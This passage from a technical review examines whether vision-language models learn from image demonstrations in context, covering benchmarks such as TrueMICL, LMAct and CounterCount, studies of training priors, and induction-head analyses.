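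But this is weak evidence for copying. LLaVA-OneVision already scored 56.9% with eight demonstrations, so each chunk of 16 contained nearly everything the model could use. The improvement also came largely from a separate encoder, which grouped the demonstrations into chunks and measured their similarity to the query. Accuracy fell to 59.3% with random chunks and 60.0% with equal weights. On a set of closed-ended questions, splitting the demonstrations into four chunks lowered LLaVA-OneVision's score from 65.2% to 43.6%.

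The method would be more informative on a task such as EuroSAT, where accuracy is still rising at several hundred demonstrations. If 20 separate chunks of 50 demonstrations matched the accuracy of a single prompt of 1,000, the model could not be building its answer from comparisons across the whole set.

### Comparing the model with an explicit copier

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Tip-Adapter*, built a classifier that can serve as a baseline. It stores CLIP's features for the labelled images and takes the similarity-weighted vote described above. It then adds CLIP's own score for how well the query matches each class name:

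> final score = α · (vote of the labelled images) + (match with the class name)

The number α sets the weight of the examples. At zero, the classifier is ordinary zero-shot CLIP.

With an early version of CLIP, the untrained vote raised ImageNet accuracy from 60.3% without examples to 62.0% with 16 images per class, and to 63.2% with 128 images per class averaged into 16 stored entries. Training the stored features raised the 63.2% to 69.7%, so the images contained useful information that the untrained vote did not use. If a language model gained much more accuracy than the vote did from the same images, it would probably be doing more than copying labels from similar examples.

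This comparison is only fair if the vote uses good features, because a weak encoder would lower the vote's accuracy and make the language model look as if it had learned the classes. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) found that SigLIP beat DINOv2 when classifying by image similarity alone, whereas DINOv2 features worked well on the wildlife species tasks of Stevens and colleagues. For open models, researchers can use features from the model's own vision encoder. For GPT-4o and Gemini, they would have to try several public encoders and report the best result. A limited search up to October 2026 found no study that ran a nearest-neighbour vote over the same hundreds of image demonstrations given to the model.

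The model and the vote could be right equally often but on different images, so equal accuracy would not prove copying. Checking whether they make the same mistakes would help. A stronger test is to replace the demonstrations most similar to each query with less similar ones from the same classes and measure how much accuracy falls. In the example with 20 looks per class, a prompt with 100 demonstrations per class contains about five that match the query's class and look. Replacing those five would cut a pure copier's accuracy from 99% to 10%, while a model that had learned the class from the other 95 would lose little.

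## Do more demonstrations help when the rule itself is new and visual?

A few demonstrations can help strong models a lot, but there is little evidence that hundreds help more. Four demonstrations raised GPT-4o's accuracy on puzzles with a hidden arithmetic operator from 8% to 100%. In a set of games and control tasks with up to 512 demonstrated episodes, most models did about as well with many episodes as with few.

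Inferring a rule is harder than classification because the right answer may appear nowhere in the prompt. A model that classifies leaves can copy the label of the most similar leaf in the demonstrations. When the answer has to be computed, copying from the most similar demonstration usually gives the wrong answer. The model must read the relevant quantities off each demonstration image, work out which operation turns them into the answer, and apply that operation to the query.

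### A puzzle with a hidden operator

Zong and colleagues test this with images that show two single digits and a question mark, which stands for plus, minus or times. A prompt with one demonstration could look like this:

> *An image of "1 ? 3".* Answer: 4. *An image of "2 ? 7".* Answer:

The demonstration combines 1 and 3 to get 4. Subtraction would give −2 and multiplication would give 3, so the operator must be plus and the answer is 9. Copying the demonstrated answer would give 4.

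One demonstration is nearly always enough to identify the operator. With digits from 0 to 9 and three operators, there are 300 possible demonstrations, and only 23 of them, such as 2 ? 2 = 4, fit more than one operator. Further demonstrations add almost no information about the rule, although they may help a model that misread the first one.

A model that reads the digits and always adds them would score about 37%, because addition sometimes gives the same result as another operator. This is a better baseline than zero, and several open models scored between 33% and 37% without demonstrations. The table shows percentage accuracy on the original puzzles and on a version that replaces every image with text.

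| Model and format | 0 shots | 1 shot | 2 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, images | 24.0 | 66.0 | 84.0 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B, images | 33.3 | 75.6 | 60.6 | 68.9 | 57.8 |
| Phi-3-Vision, images | 0.0 | 42.2 | 45.6 | 51.7 | 54.4 |
| InternLM-XComposer2, images | 26.1 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 39.4 | 28.9 |
| InternLM-XComposer2, text | 15.0 | 50.0 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 83.3 |
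| Qwen-VL-Chat, images | 15.0 | 10.0 | 17.2 | 18.9 | 25.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, text | 0.0 | 45.0 | 56.7 | 63.3 | 71.7 |
| LLaVA-Next-7B, images | 10.6 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-Next-7B, text | 10.0 | 40.0 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 68.3 |

With text, all three models in the comparison improved at every step. With images, only Qwen-VL-Chat ended clearly higher than it began, and it still scored below the 37% baseline. Zong and colleagues say text works better because it removes the difficulty of perception and takes up far fewer tokens. Length certainly matters for LLaVA-Next-7B, which cannot fit eight demonstrations because it uses 576 tokens per image and has a context window of about 4,000 tokens.

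Perception is probably not the whole problem. Without demonstrations, InternLM-XComposer2 and Qwen-VL-Chat did better with images than with text, so they could read at least some of the digits. Zong and colleagues report that using the wrong operator was a very common mistake. But the query changes to text along with the demonstrations, as in *TwinICL*, so the gap may not come from the demonstration images alone.

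The models' training may also matter. With eight image demonstrations, the base version of Qwen-VL scored 56.7%, more than twice the 25.0% of Qwen-VL-Chat, the version trained to follow instructions. IDEFICS-9B did not show this pattern. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help, and with eight demonstrations it lowered InternLM-XComposer2's score from 28.9% to 5.0%.

### The answers alone can reveal the operator

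GPT-4V's rise from 24% to 92% looks like strong evidence that it learned from the demonstration images, but the demonstrated answers alone could produce a similar curve. A negative answer can come only from subtraction, and an answer above 18 only from multiplication. A model could therefore ignore the demonstration images and follow a simple procedure:

1. If any demonstrated answer is negative, subtract.
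2. If any is above 18, multiply.
3. Otherwise, add.

If all digit pairs are equally common, 45% of subtractions give a negative result and 41% of multiplications give a result above 18. With n demonstrations, the chance of seeing at least one such answer is 1 − 0.55ⁿ for subtraction and 1 − 0.59ⁿ for multiplication. A model that reads the query correctly and follows this procedure would score about 64% with one demonstration, 80% with two, 93% with four and 99% with eight. GPT-4V scored 66%, 84%, 92% and 92%.

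A model that learned from the images could produce the same scores, so the similarity does not show that GPT-4V worked this way. The task therefore needs a control without demonstration images. Using only demonstrations with answers from 0 to 9, which all three operators can produce, would remove most of the clue.

In another of Zong and colleagues' tasks, which leaks less, each demonstration shows two photographs and an invented word for whether they show the same kind of object. As with the invented names for objects, the baseline is 50%. On 400 test items, LLaVA-OneVision-72B reached 70.3% with five demonstrations and GPT-4V 58.3% with four. LLaVA-OneVision's score is about nine standard errors above 50%, so it had almost certainly learned something about the relation from the demonstration images. LongVA-7B scored exactly 50.0% at every number of demonstrations, as it would if it always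 gave the same word. The two smaller versions of LLaVA-OneVision also failed, which suggests that size matters on this task.

### From 16 to 64 demonstrations

Zong and colleagues also gave five open models 16, 32 and 64 demonstrations. The best score on the operator puzzles was 20.0%, well below what a model would score by always adding. InternLM-XComposer2 fell from 28.9% with eight demonstrations to zero with 16, and stayed at zero with more. The five models did not include GPT-4V or LLaVA-OneVision-72B, and all of them had already done badly with eight demonstrations, so the result mainly shows that weak models do not recover when given more.

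A counting task gave slightly better results. Each image contains coloured solids, the text names a property such as "colour: red", and the answer is the number of objects with that property. IDEFICS-9B rose from 27.2% with eight demonstrations to 30.5% with 64, and OpenFlamingo-9B from 16.3% to 25.7%. But the text contains clues here too. A property followed by a small number suggests counting, and a longer list of answers shows which numbers are common, so these gains are weak evidence that the models used the demonstration images.

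None of these rules needs dozens of demonstrations. Hundreds would be useful for a rule with many unknown parts, such as a score that adds up 50 visible features with different weights. Determining those weights would take at least 50 demonstrations, and more if some answers were wrong or rounded. A flat curve on the operator puzzles is weak evidence of how a model would handle such a rule.

### TrueMICL and its control without images

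*True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* introduced TrueMICL, a set of seven tasks meant to be unsolvable without the demonstration images. The images are simple so that reading them should not be the main difficulty, but the relation between image and answer is unusual. In the clock task, for example, a model must infer that the answer is the product of the two numbers the hands point to. The question in every demonstration refers only to "the result of the following mathematical expression", so the text gives neither the numbers nor the operation.

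The other tasks include completing number palindromes, finding the odd feature in a group of shapes, and naming film characters whose pictures appeared after the models' training ended. The study compared results from four demonstrations with and without their images. The averages below cover all seven tasks, and the last column gives results after DARA, a small adjustment to the model's attention.

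| Model | Zero-shot | 4 shots, text only | 4 shots, with images | 4 shots, with images and DARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 36.4 | 41.0 | 77.7 | 83.0 |
| Idefics3-8B | 26.0 | 29.1 | 42.0 | 48.7 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 23.0 | 27.9 | 44.6 | 52.8 |

With text-only demonstrations, Qwen2-VL kept 11% of its gain over zero-shot, Idefics3 kept 19% and Phi-3.5-Vision kept 22%. But in the early few-shot studies, models often kept most of their gain without the images. These results are strong evidence that recent open models can use demonstration images when the task requires them.

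Text dominance therefore depends on the task as well as the model. The same Qwen2-VL relied on the demonstration images when they contained the rule, but made little use of them on the everyday photographs of VQAv2, where they added little information. It scored 78.6% there without demonstrations, 78.7% with text-only ones and 79.1% with ones that included the images.

The averages hide large differences between tasks:

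| Task | Qwen2-VL zero-shot | Qwen2-VL text only | Qwen2-VL with images | GPT-4o zero-shot | GPT-4o with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden operator | 13.7 | 18.7 | 67.3 | 8.0 | 100.0 |
| Clock | 24.0 | 27.7 | 31.0 | 2.0 | 87.0 |
| Odd feature | 41.3 | 46.3 | 86.7 | 26.0 | 99.0 |
| Counting | 34.3 | 41.7 | 86.0 | 4.0 | 96.0 |
| Sudoku | 88.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 94.0 | 100.0 |
| Palindromes | 30.3 | 38.3 | 96.0 | 33.0 | 97.0 |

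Sudoku fails the dataset's own requirement, because both models nearly solve it without any demonstrations. On a harder version, demonstrations raised GPT-4o's score from zero to 91%. But this ability is far from general. Qwen2-VL gained only seven points on the clock task, and Idefics3 and Phi-3.5-Vision scored 16.0% and 14.3% on the hidden-operator task even with images.

TrueMICL took the operator task from Zong and colleagues, so the demonstrated answers may reveal the operator here too. Qwen2-VL apparently gained little from these answers, scoring only 18.7% with text-only demonstrations. GPT-4o has no text-only control, so its perfect score on this task may not reflect learning from the images. Its large gains on the palindromes and the odd-feature task are harder to explain from the text.

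The study also compared random demonstrations with ones whose images resembled the query. Similar demonstrations added 9 to 17 points for the three open models on film characters, a classification task in which the model names the character. On the other six tasks, in which the model has to work out a rule, average scores changed by no more than two points.

TrueMICL shows that models can learn a visual rule from four demonstrations, but it doesn't show whether they keep improving with 400. The study tested up to 32 demonstrations on two tasks, but estimated that Qwen2-VL could reliably handle about ten images.

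### Giving the images more attention

DARA, short for Dynamic Attention Reallocation, tests whether models would do better if they paid more attention to the pictures. In a transformer, each token computes a score for every token it can attend to, and a softmax function turns these scores into shares that add up to 1. DARA multiplies the scores of each image's tokens by a learned factor f:

> new score = f · (old score)

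Each attention head in the first layer has one factor per image. Four demonstrations and a query make five images, so with 32 heads there are 5 × 32 = 160 factors to train, while the rest of the model stays fixed. Training uses the task's 30 support examples.

If an image token has a score of 2 and a text token a score of 2.5, the image token gets 38% of the attention. Multiplying the image token's score by 1.3 raises it to 2.6 and its share to 52%. But the same factor has the opposite effect on negative scores. If the scores are −2 and −1.5, it lowers the image token's share from 38% to 25%. A factor above 1 therefore does not guarantee images more attention, though in practice their total share rose from 28% to 46.7%.

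DARA added 5.3 points to Qwen2-VL's average, 6.7 to Idefics3's and 8.2 to Phi-3.5-Vision's. Such a large effect from so few parameters supports the view that these models underuse the pictures, but training on examples of the same task may also teach the model something about the task. To check this, the study trained the factors on one task and tested them on another. Part of the benefit carried over, with Qwen2-VL still gaining up to 4.7 points, though sometimes almost nothing.

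More attention to the images does not solve the harder puzzles. With DARA, Idefics3 scored only 21.3% on the hidden-operator task. Ordinary fine-tuning of millions of parameters raised its score to 67.7%, which suggests that the model could read most of the digits and do the arithmetic but could not work out the operation from the prompt.

### Hundreds of demonstrations in games

*LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo et al., 2025) tested much longer prompts, with up to 512 demonstration episodes and a million tokens. Each episode is a whole game or run by an expert program, with up to 100 steps. Each step pairs an observation with the expert's action. The prompt does not explain the task, although it sometimes lists the legal actions. The models included GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

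Two of the six tasks used only text: crosswords, and controlling a simulated running cheetah. The Atari game Phoenix used only images. The other three came in both formats:

| Task | With text | With images |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world: move to a target on a 10 × 10 grid | Gemini models improved with more demonstrations when given coordinates; most models got worse when given a grid drawn in characters | Both Gemini 1.5 models improved; GPT-4o started high and did not improve |
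| Chess against a very weak program | Models nearly always lost, and more demonstrations had little effect | Same |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | o1 played at expert level | o1 hardly beat random play |

Performance on the six tasks mostly did not depend on the number of demonstrations. The main exception is the grid world, where the results for Gemini 1.5 are the best evidence in this study that long sequences of image demonstrations can help. These results do not prove that the model used the images, because the demonstrated moves are text and are enough to show that the task is about moving in four directions. Ruoss and colleagues did not blank the demonstration images while leaving the current grid visible to test this.

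The chess results are much less informative because playing skill affects the score. The demonstrations came from the strongest setting of Stockfish, a chess program far better than any human, so a model could understand every demonstration and still fail to find moves that good. The rules of chess are also familiar from training, so the demonstrations did not have to teach a new rule. Models lost with text as well as images, so their losses with images are not evidence that they ignored the pictures.

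Tic-tac-toe allows a better comparison. o1's success with text shows that it had the necessary skill, so its failure with images must have something to do with handling images. But the current board was also an image, so o1 may have misread that board rather than failed to learn from the demonstrations. Showing o1 one board and asking it to write down the position would have tested this. Fewer episodes also fit into the prompt as images. Ruoss and colleagues give the example of a model with room for 256 episodes as text but only 16 as images.

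The text-only tasks suggest that images are not the main reason for the flat curves. More demonstrations made little difference to most models on crosswords. On the cheetah task, most did best with one or two episodes and got worse with more. Ruoss and colleagues call such declines "in-context interference" and do not establish their cause.

In a control experiment, the model saw one episode and then had to play the same episode again. Every model except o1-mini did well, so the flat curves are not due to a complete inability to find and use what is in the context. But the control used one episode, not hundreds, and a model could pass it without looking at any demonstration image by repeating the demonstrated actions in order.

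In the Atari game Phoenix, holding down the fire button produces only one shot, so the models' tendency to repeat their last action can hide whatever they have learned. None of them beat random button presses. Almost all improved slightly with one demonstration episode, which covers only about six seconds of play. The Gemini models, the only ones that could fit more episodes, did not improve further with them.

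### Learning from documents, tables and figures

*CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on learning from material such as scientific papers, financial reports and maps. The best of six models scored 0.2847 overall on a scale from 0 to 1, across 3,443 questions. More than half of the questions ask the model to find or combine visual evidence, as in planning a route on an underground map, and do not require it to learn a new rule. The low score therefore does not by itself show a severe failure to learn from visual context.

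Only 677 questions fall clearly under what Wei and colleagues call "new knowledge learning". In 581 of these, the model must give the conclusions of a medical paper, and in the other 96 it must follow rules or procedures in a context whose tables appear as images. The open model InternVL3.5-30B-A3B did best in this category, while Qwen3.5-Plus did best at applying new facts with familiar methods.

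These questions provide a document to learn from rather than solved examples, so they do not test whether more demonstrations help. Wei and colleagues also deliberately lowered the scores by using Qwen3.5-Plus to screen the questions they took from public benchmarks and removing those that seemed solvable by shortcuts. The remaining questions are a better test of context use, but the screening may have affected the ranking because Qwen3.5-Plus was one of the models they compared.

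## Do demonstrations make a model trust the image over its expectations?

They can, at least in large open models given 16 to 32 demonstrations. In the Princeton University study *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, 16 demonstrations raised the accuracy of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL by 27.2 points on images that contradict its expectations, but by only 2.9 points on ordinary images. Tests with blank demonstration images suggest that the text of the demonstrations alone does not produce this gain.

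### How strong the expectations are

A training prior is an expectation a model learned in training, such as "birds have two legs". In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, to count the legs in images of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. The models were right 2.12% of the time, although they made no mistakes on a set of unaltered images. A simple classifier using features from vision encoders reached 95% accuracy on leg counting, so the encoders do capture the extra leg.

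The problem persists in newer models. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on counting in pairs of ordinary and altered images. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored above 97% on both. In 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual number. Warning them that some images were altered and telling them to count only what they saw raised accuracy by just 4.3 points.

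Showing the models more images has had mixed results. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that placing the original image beside the altered one often helps, but some models barely change or rely on their priors even more. Vo and colleagues found that a few demonstrations of altered subjects, such as five-legged pumas, did not help. Some reasoning models' outputs even included doubts about whether the demonstrations were valid.

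### The Princeton experiment

The Princeton researchers suspected that earlier tests had used too few demonstrations with too little variety in their answers. They built five tasks, each with ordinary and altered images:

| Task | Example of an altered image | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting an animal's legs | A three-legged peacock | 90 | 110 |
| Naming an animal's colour | A pink raven | 120 | 120 |
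| Naming a traffic sign's shape | A diamond-shaped stop sign | 120 | 120 |
| Naming the direction an object faces | An object turned to face upwards | 160 | 80 |
| Naming the position of one object relative to another | Two objects in an unusual arrangement | 160 | 80 |

Google's Gemini produced both kinds of image, so a model could not identify the altered ones just by their artificial look. Two annotators labelled every image without knowing the intended answer, and the researchers kept only the images for which both chose that answer.

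The prompts contained 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations, divided as evenly as possible among the possible answers. Where possible, half showed ordinary images and half altered ones. The researchers averaged the results over ten sets of demonstrations.

Demonstrations should raise accuracy about equally on ordinary and altered images if they only teach the answer format, but mainly on altered images if they make the model rely less on its prior. To see why, suppose a model answers a share w of the queries by looking at the image and is right on those with probability a. It answers the rest from its prior, which is always right on ordinary images and always wrong on altered ones.

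> accuracy on altered images = w · a
>
> accuracy on ordinary images = w · a + (1 − w)

Suppose the model answers correctly 90% of the time when it relies on the image (a = 0.9), and demonstrations raise the share of cases in which it does so, w, from 0.6 to 0.9. Accuracy on altered images then rises from 54% to 81%, while accuracy on ordinary images falls from 94% to 91%, because the prior is correct for ordinary images and reading the image is slightly less reliable.

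### Large models gain most on altered images

The two largest Qwen3-VL models show roughly this pattern. With 16 demonstrations, the 32-billion-parameter model gained 15.1 points on altered images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. The table gives the change for each task in percentage points, with altered images first and ordinary images second.

| Task | 4B | 8B | 32B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
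| Counting | +11.0 / −5.7 | +8.6 / 0.0 | +32.6 / −7.0 | +29.4 / −6.3 |
| Colour | +0.3 / +6.2 | +6.7 / +3.3 | +15.3 / −3.8 | +18.9 / +2.3 |
| Shape | +2.3 / +8.8 | +4.8 / +7.5 | +12.3 / 0.0 | +15.6 / +0.2 |
| Direction | +8.5 / +6.6 | −11.5 / +0.5 | +21.0 / −0.5 | +39.8 / +3.0 |
| Position | +1.2 / −0.9 | −3.4 / +7.8 | +5.2 / −0.2 | +12.3 / +2.9 |

The 4B and 8B models improved less, and their gains were often larger on ordinary images than on altered ones. This fits the researchers' view that smaller models use demonstrations mainly to learn the format.

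On the colour task, the 32B model's accuracy rose from 70.0% to 96.7% on altered images but fell from 91.7% to 87.9% on ordinary ones. High starting scores on ordinary images do not explain the difference, because they could leave little room for improvement but would not make accuracy fall.

The direction task is weaker evidence because the correct answer is "up" or "down" for every altered image and never for an ordinary one. A model that merely started giving those two answers more often would improve only on altered images. The colour task avoids this problem because each of its six colours is one animal's natural colour and also appears in altered images.

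The direction of the gains is more certain than their size. The rise from 70.0% to 96.7% is a gain of 26.7 points, but the breakdown by task gives 15.3. The 32B model's figures are also inconsistent. Ordinary images make up 56% of the set, so a loss of 1.6 points on them and a gain of 15.1 on the rest should produce an overall gain of 5.7 points, but the reported gain is 9.7.

A similar problem affects the comparison of model families. The next table compares the reported overall gains with gains recalculated from the scores on the five tasks, weighting each task by its number of images.

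| Model | Reported gain with 16 demonstrations | Gain recalculated from the task scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 15.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 30.3 | 19.6 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 18.3 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.5 | 11.1 |

For three of the five models, the reported zero-shot average is 13 to 15 points below the average of the task scores, which inflates the gain. After recalculation, every family still gains, but Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 gain only a little, so the claim of large gains across all five families is doubtful.

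The Princeton result does not necessarily contradict that of Vo and colleagues. More demonstrations and more varied answers may explain the difference, but the choice of models may too, because Vo and colleagues mainly tested closed models and the Princeton researchers tested only open ones. Testing Gemini or a GPT model on the Princeton prompts would help separate these explanations.

### Demonstrations did not fix weak counting

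Demonstrations helped less when the altered animals had four or five legs than when they had fewer. If the prior were the only obstacle, the number of legs should not have mattered so much.

To remove the prior, the researchers used 450 images of 8 to 16 plain shapes. The effect of demonstrations varied with the number of shapes, and for some counts, such as 10 and 15, accuracy fell below its zero-shot level. The researchers conclude that demonstrations can lead a model to use an ability it already has, but do not reliably strengthen a weak one. In many-shot prompting, a model that miscounts legs may also misread many of the demonstrations meant to help it.

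With demonstrations, the 32B model did resist an explicit statement of the prior. Adding a sentence such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" before the question lowered its zero-shot counting score from 33.0% to 28.9%. With 16 demonstrations, it scored 51.0% with the added sentence and 53.7% without it. Letting models reason before answering did not consistently help the larger ones.

### What changes in the model's use of the query image

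The Princeton researchers also measured which parts of the query image the model attended to when it answered. They used two methods that translate each visual token's internal representation into related words. They classed tokens whose words included "peacock" as prior cues, because recognising the bird suggests two legs, and tokens whose words included "legs" as grounding cues, because those tokens support the correct count.

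Qwen3-VL divides each query image into 256 visual tokens, so evenly spread attention would give each token about 3.9 thousandths of the total. With 16 demonstrations, the 32B model's attention to the average prior cue fell by 2.9 thousandths, and its attention to the average grounding cue rose by 1.2 thousandths. Attention shifted in the same direction in two Gemma 4 models. In the 4B Qwen3-VL model, attention to prior cues fell even more, by 3.4 thousandths, but accuracy improved much less than in the 32B model, so this shift alone is not enough to produce a comparable gain.

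A change in attention may accompany better answers without causing them. To test for a causal effect, the researchers gave the model no demonstrations and stopped it from attending to the prior cues while it wrote its answer. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens that were neither kind of cue. These are the 32B model's scores on ordinary and altered images together:

| Task | Zero-shot | Random tokens hidden | Prior cues hidden | 16 demonstrations |
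|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 32.1 | 28.2 | 46.3 | 54.4 |
| Colour | 80.3 | 83.8 | 95.3 | 92.2 |
| Shape | 86.4 | 79.2 | 92.6 | 94.5 |
| Direction | 73.2 | 70.0 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Position | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.2 | 71.0 |

Hiding prior cues scored higher than both zero-shot prompting and the random control on every task, and the same was true for Gemma 4 31B. This is good evidence that the prior cues cause some of the errors. The control is imperfect because random tokens outside the cues will often fall on the background. Hiding random parts of the animal would have been a closer comparison.

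Another test hid the grounding cues but kept the 16 demonstrations in the prompt. Accuracy dropped from 54.4% to 24.3% on counting, from 92.2% to 68.2% on colour and from 94.5% to 73.8% on shape. With demonstrations, the model was therefore relying heavily on the relevant parts of the query image.

However, all of these tests concern the query image. Hiding prior cues improved the answers without any demonstrations, so the model already had the visual ability it needed. The demonstrations prompted it to use that ability, but they might have done so through their text. For example, the model could infer from answers such as "1", "3" and "5" that some of the animals have unusual numbers of legs.

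### Are the demonstration images necessary?

The best evidence that they are comes from the blank-image control with 16 demonstrations, which covered colour and shape as well as counting.

| Task | Zero-shot | 16 intact demonstrations | 16 with blank images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 32.1 | 54.4 | 28.4 |
| Colour | 80.3 | 92.2 | 76.2 |
| Shape | 86.4 | 94.5 | 81.5 |

With blank images, the entire gain disappeared on all three tasks and accuracy fell below the zero-shot score. This makes particular sense for the colour task, where the question never names the animal. The answer "pink" could describe an ordinary flamingo or an altered raven, so only the picture shows that a demonstration violates the model's expectations.

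Blank images can lower accuracy, so these scores may understate how well a model could do from the text alone. Demonstrations with the images deleted would be a useful second control, but the Princeton researchers did not test them.

In further counting tests, accuracy depended on the content of the demonstrations. Sixteen demonstrations of counting plain shapes raised accuracy on animal legs from 32.1% to 43.5%, about half the full gain, although they included no altered animals. Demonstrations about the colours of plain shapes lowered it to 20.2%, and those about traffic signs to 25.2%, so a long prompt of correct answers is not enough to raise accuracy. When the researchers removed the question from the demonstrations and the query but kept the images and answers, accuracy was 38.9%, still above the zero-shot score.

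In the shuffled-label test, the 235B model's accuracy fell from 81.1% zero-shot to 57.5% with 32 demonstrations, while the 2B model's barely changed, from 63.7% to 63.4%. The large model was evidently using the demonstration images, while the small one behaved as expected under text dominance.

But this test used simple drawings of shapes, for which the model has no prior to override, so it doesn't show how correct labels contribute to the gains on altered images. Seeing a pink raven might be enough for the model to infer that colours in this set are unusual, whatever the raven's label. Shuffling the labels of the altered images would show whether the gains depend on correct pairings or only on seeing the unusual colours.

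Together, the blank-image and shuffled-label results are strong evidence that large open models use demonstration images in short prompts, but much weaker evidence about prompts with hundreds of images. The larger Qwen3-VL models were still improving between 16 and 32 demonstrations, but some other models had already declined. Qwen3.5 4B, for instance, fell from 95.0% to 23.3% on counting plain shapes when given 16 demonstrations.

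The researchers suggest that such declines may occur because 16 or 32 demonstrations can take up more than 100,000 tokens, which for 32 demonstrations is over 3,000 tokens each. But at the resolution in these tests, Qwen3-VL uses 256 tokens per image, or about 290 per demonstration with its text, so 32 demonstrations take up only about 9,000 tokens. Qwen3-VL therefore has room for a many-shot version of the experiment, although this would need a larger collection of images.

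### Can demonstrations reverse what an answer means?

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Introspection to Best Practices*, tested a different conflict with what models have learned. They used yes/no questions about images and reversed the answers in eight demonstrations, so that "yes" meant the description was wrong. They graded the test questions against the normal answers, so a model that adopted the reversed rule would score below 50%.

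No model adopted the rule from random demonstrations, or from ones chosen for having images similar to the query image. The six open models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, scored well below 50% only when the demonstrations had questions similar to the query's. GPT-4o gave factual answers in every condition. Xu and colleagues suspect that its safety training stopped it from giving false answers, but did not test this. In text-only experiments, by contrast, large models followed reversed labels.

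The Princeton researchers object that models can learn to reverse answers without relying on visual evidence. This is a fair criticism of the positive results, since a model could copy the reversed answer from a similar question, but it is a weaker objection to the test itself. If a demonstration asks whether there are two cats and answers "no", you can usually tell that the answer is false only by looking at the image. A model that reversed its answers after random demonstrations would probably have done so by comparing the images with the answers, but none of the models did.

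The objection is stronger for another of Xu and colleagues' tests, in which none of the 500 questions can be answered from the image and the right response is to say so. Random demonstrations raised the score of the 80-billion-parameter IDEFICS from 2.0% to 59.6% and that of GPT-4o from 28.2% to 33.4%. But a model that replied "I don't know" every time would have scored 100% without looking at any image. Including answerable questions would have exposed this strategy.

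A third test asked models to count how often a letter occurred in a word shown as a picture. Randomly chosen demonstrations raised GPT-4o's score from 77.4% to 91.4%. The open model Emu1 rose from 24.6% to 79.4%, and its score stayed between 77.8% and 79.4% under all seven ways of choosing demonstrations. Such stable scores could mean that Emu1 learned to give the most common answer, which would be "1" if most of the letters occurred only once. Without a test using blank demonstration images, or a tally of how often each number was the correct answer, we cannot tell how much of these gains came from the pictures.

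Xu and colleagues did alter the images in other tasks, with four demonstrations. Removing or replacing the images made little difference on medical questions and on images in unusual styles, which supports text dominance. On a task of extracting specific entries from documents, the same changes lowered accuracy, sometimes to well below the zero-shot score. Adding noise to the images hardly mattered, so the models were probably using the legible content of the documents. But this result rests on few correct answers, since the only open model that could do the task reasonably well, IDEFICS2-8B, solved 30 of 200 cases with intact demonstrations.

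## What do attention and intervention studies show inside open models?

Attention and intervention studies show that a small share of a model's components can link a query image with the label of a matching demonstration. In the most direct test, disabling five such components removed about two thirds of a 3-billion-parameter model's advantage over guessing. But that model's prompt contained only two demonstrations, and a limited search up to October 2026 found no study of the internals of a model given hundreds of labelled images.

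### Heads that match and copy

Each attention head in a transformer uses its shares of attention to form a weighted sum of what it reads from the tokens up to that point:

> output of a head = share₁ · value₁ + share₂ · value₂ + …

Each value is a vector that the head computes from the attended token. The model adds the head's output to its representation of the current token, where later layers can use it.

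*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "early blight" has occurred in a prompt and "early" appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier "blight" and makes it a more likely next word. A head in an early layer first records in each token which token came before it, and the induction head then uses this record to find a token that followed "early".

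A visual counterpart would be more complicated, because two photographs of early blight share no identical tokens and each may take up hundreds of them. The label of each demonstration would first have to carry information about its own image, and the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer, would have to carry information about the query image. A later head could then match the two and copy the label. In text, at least, heads can match by meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words by meaning, which text models use to translate single words, alongside heads that copy exact tokens.

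Such a visual head would do nearest-neighbour copying. If its score for a demonstration's label is β times the similarity s of the two images, softmax gives that label a share of the attention proportional to exp(βs), the same weight as in the similarity-weighted vote. In the earlier example with six leaves, the closest leaf's label would get 78% of the attention, and the two early-blight labels together would get 82%.

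### Direct evidence from a small model

Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, first looked for these heads in two-layer transformers trained on artificial data. Each prompt held eight labelled examples, and each example combined two random vectors, one standing in for text and the other for an image. The test classes were new, so the model could get the label only from the prompt. It was right 97.0% of the time with its induction head and 6.2% without it, about what guessing among 16 labels would give. Setting the image-like vectors to zero cut accuracy to 33.6%, so the model relied on them as well as on the text-like vectors.

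They then ranked the attention heads of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Zong and colleagues' task with invented object names, using two demonstrations. The intact model scored 74%. Disabling its five strongest induction heads lowered this to 58%. Disabling the five strongest heads that record the previous token as well lowered it to 56%, not far above the 50% baseline.

Seven of the model's ten strongest heads were also among the 20 strongest in the text-only model it was built on, so most of this mechanism predates the visual training. Huang, Roth and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the task. Throughout fine-tuning, the model answered with a name from the prompt, and its accuracy rose together with its induction heads' attention to the matching label.

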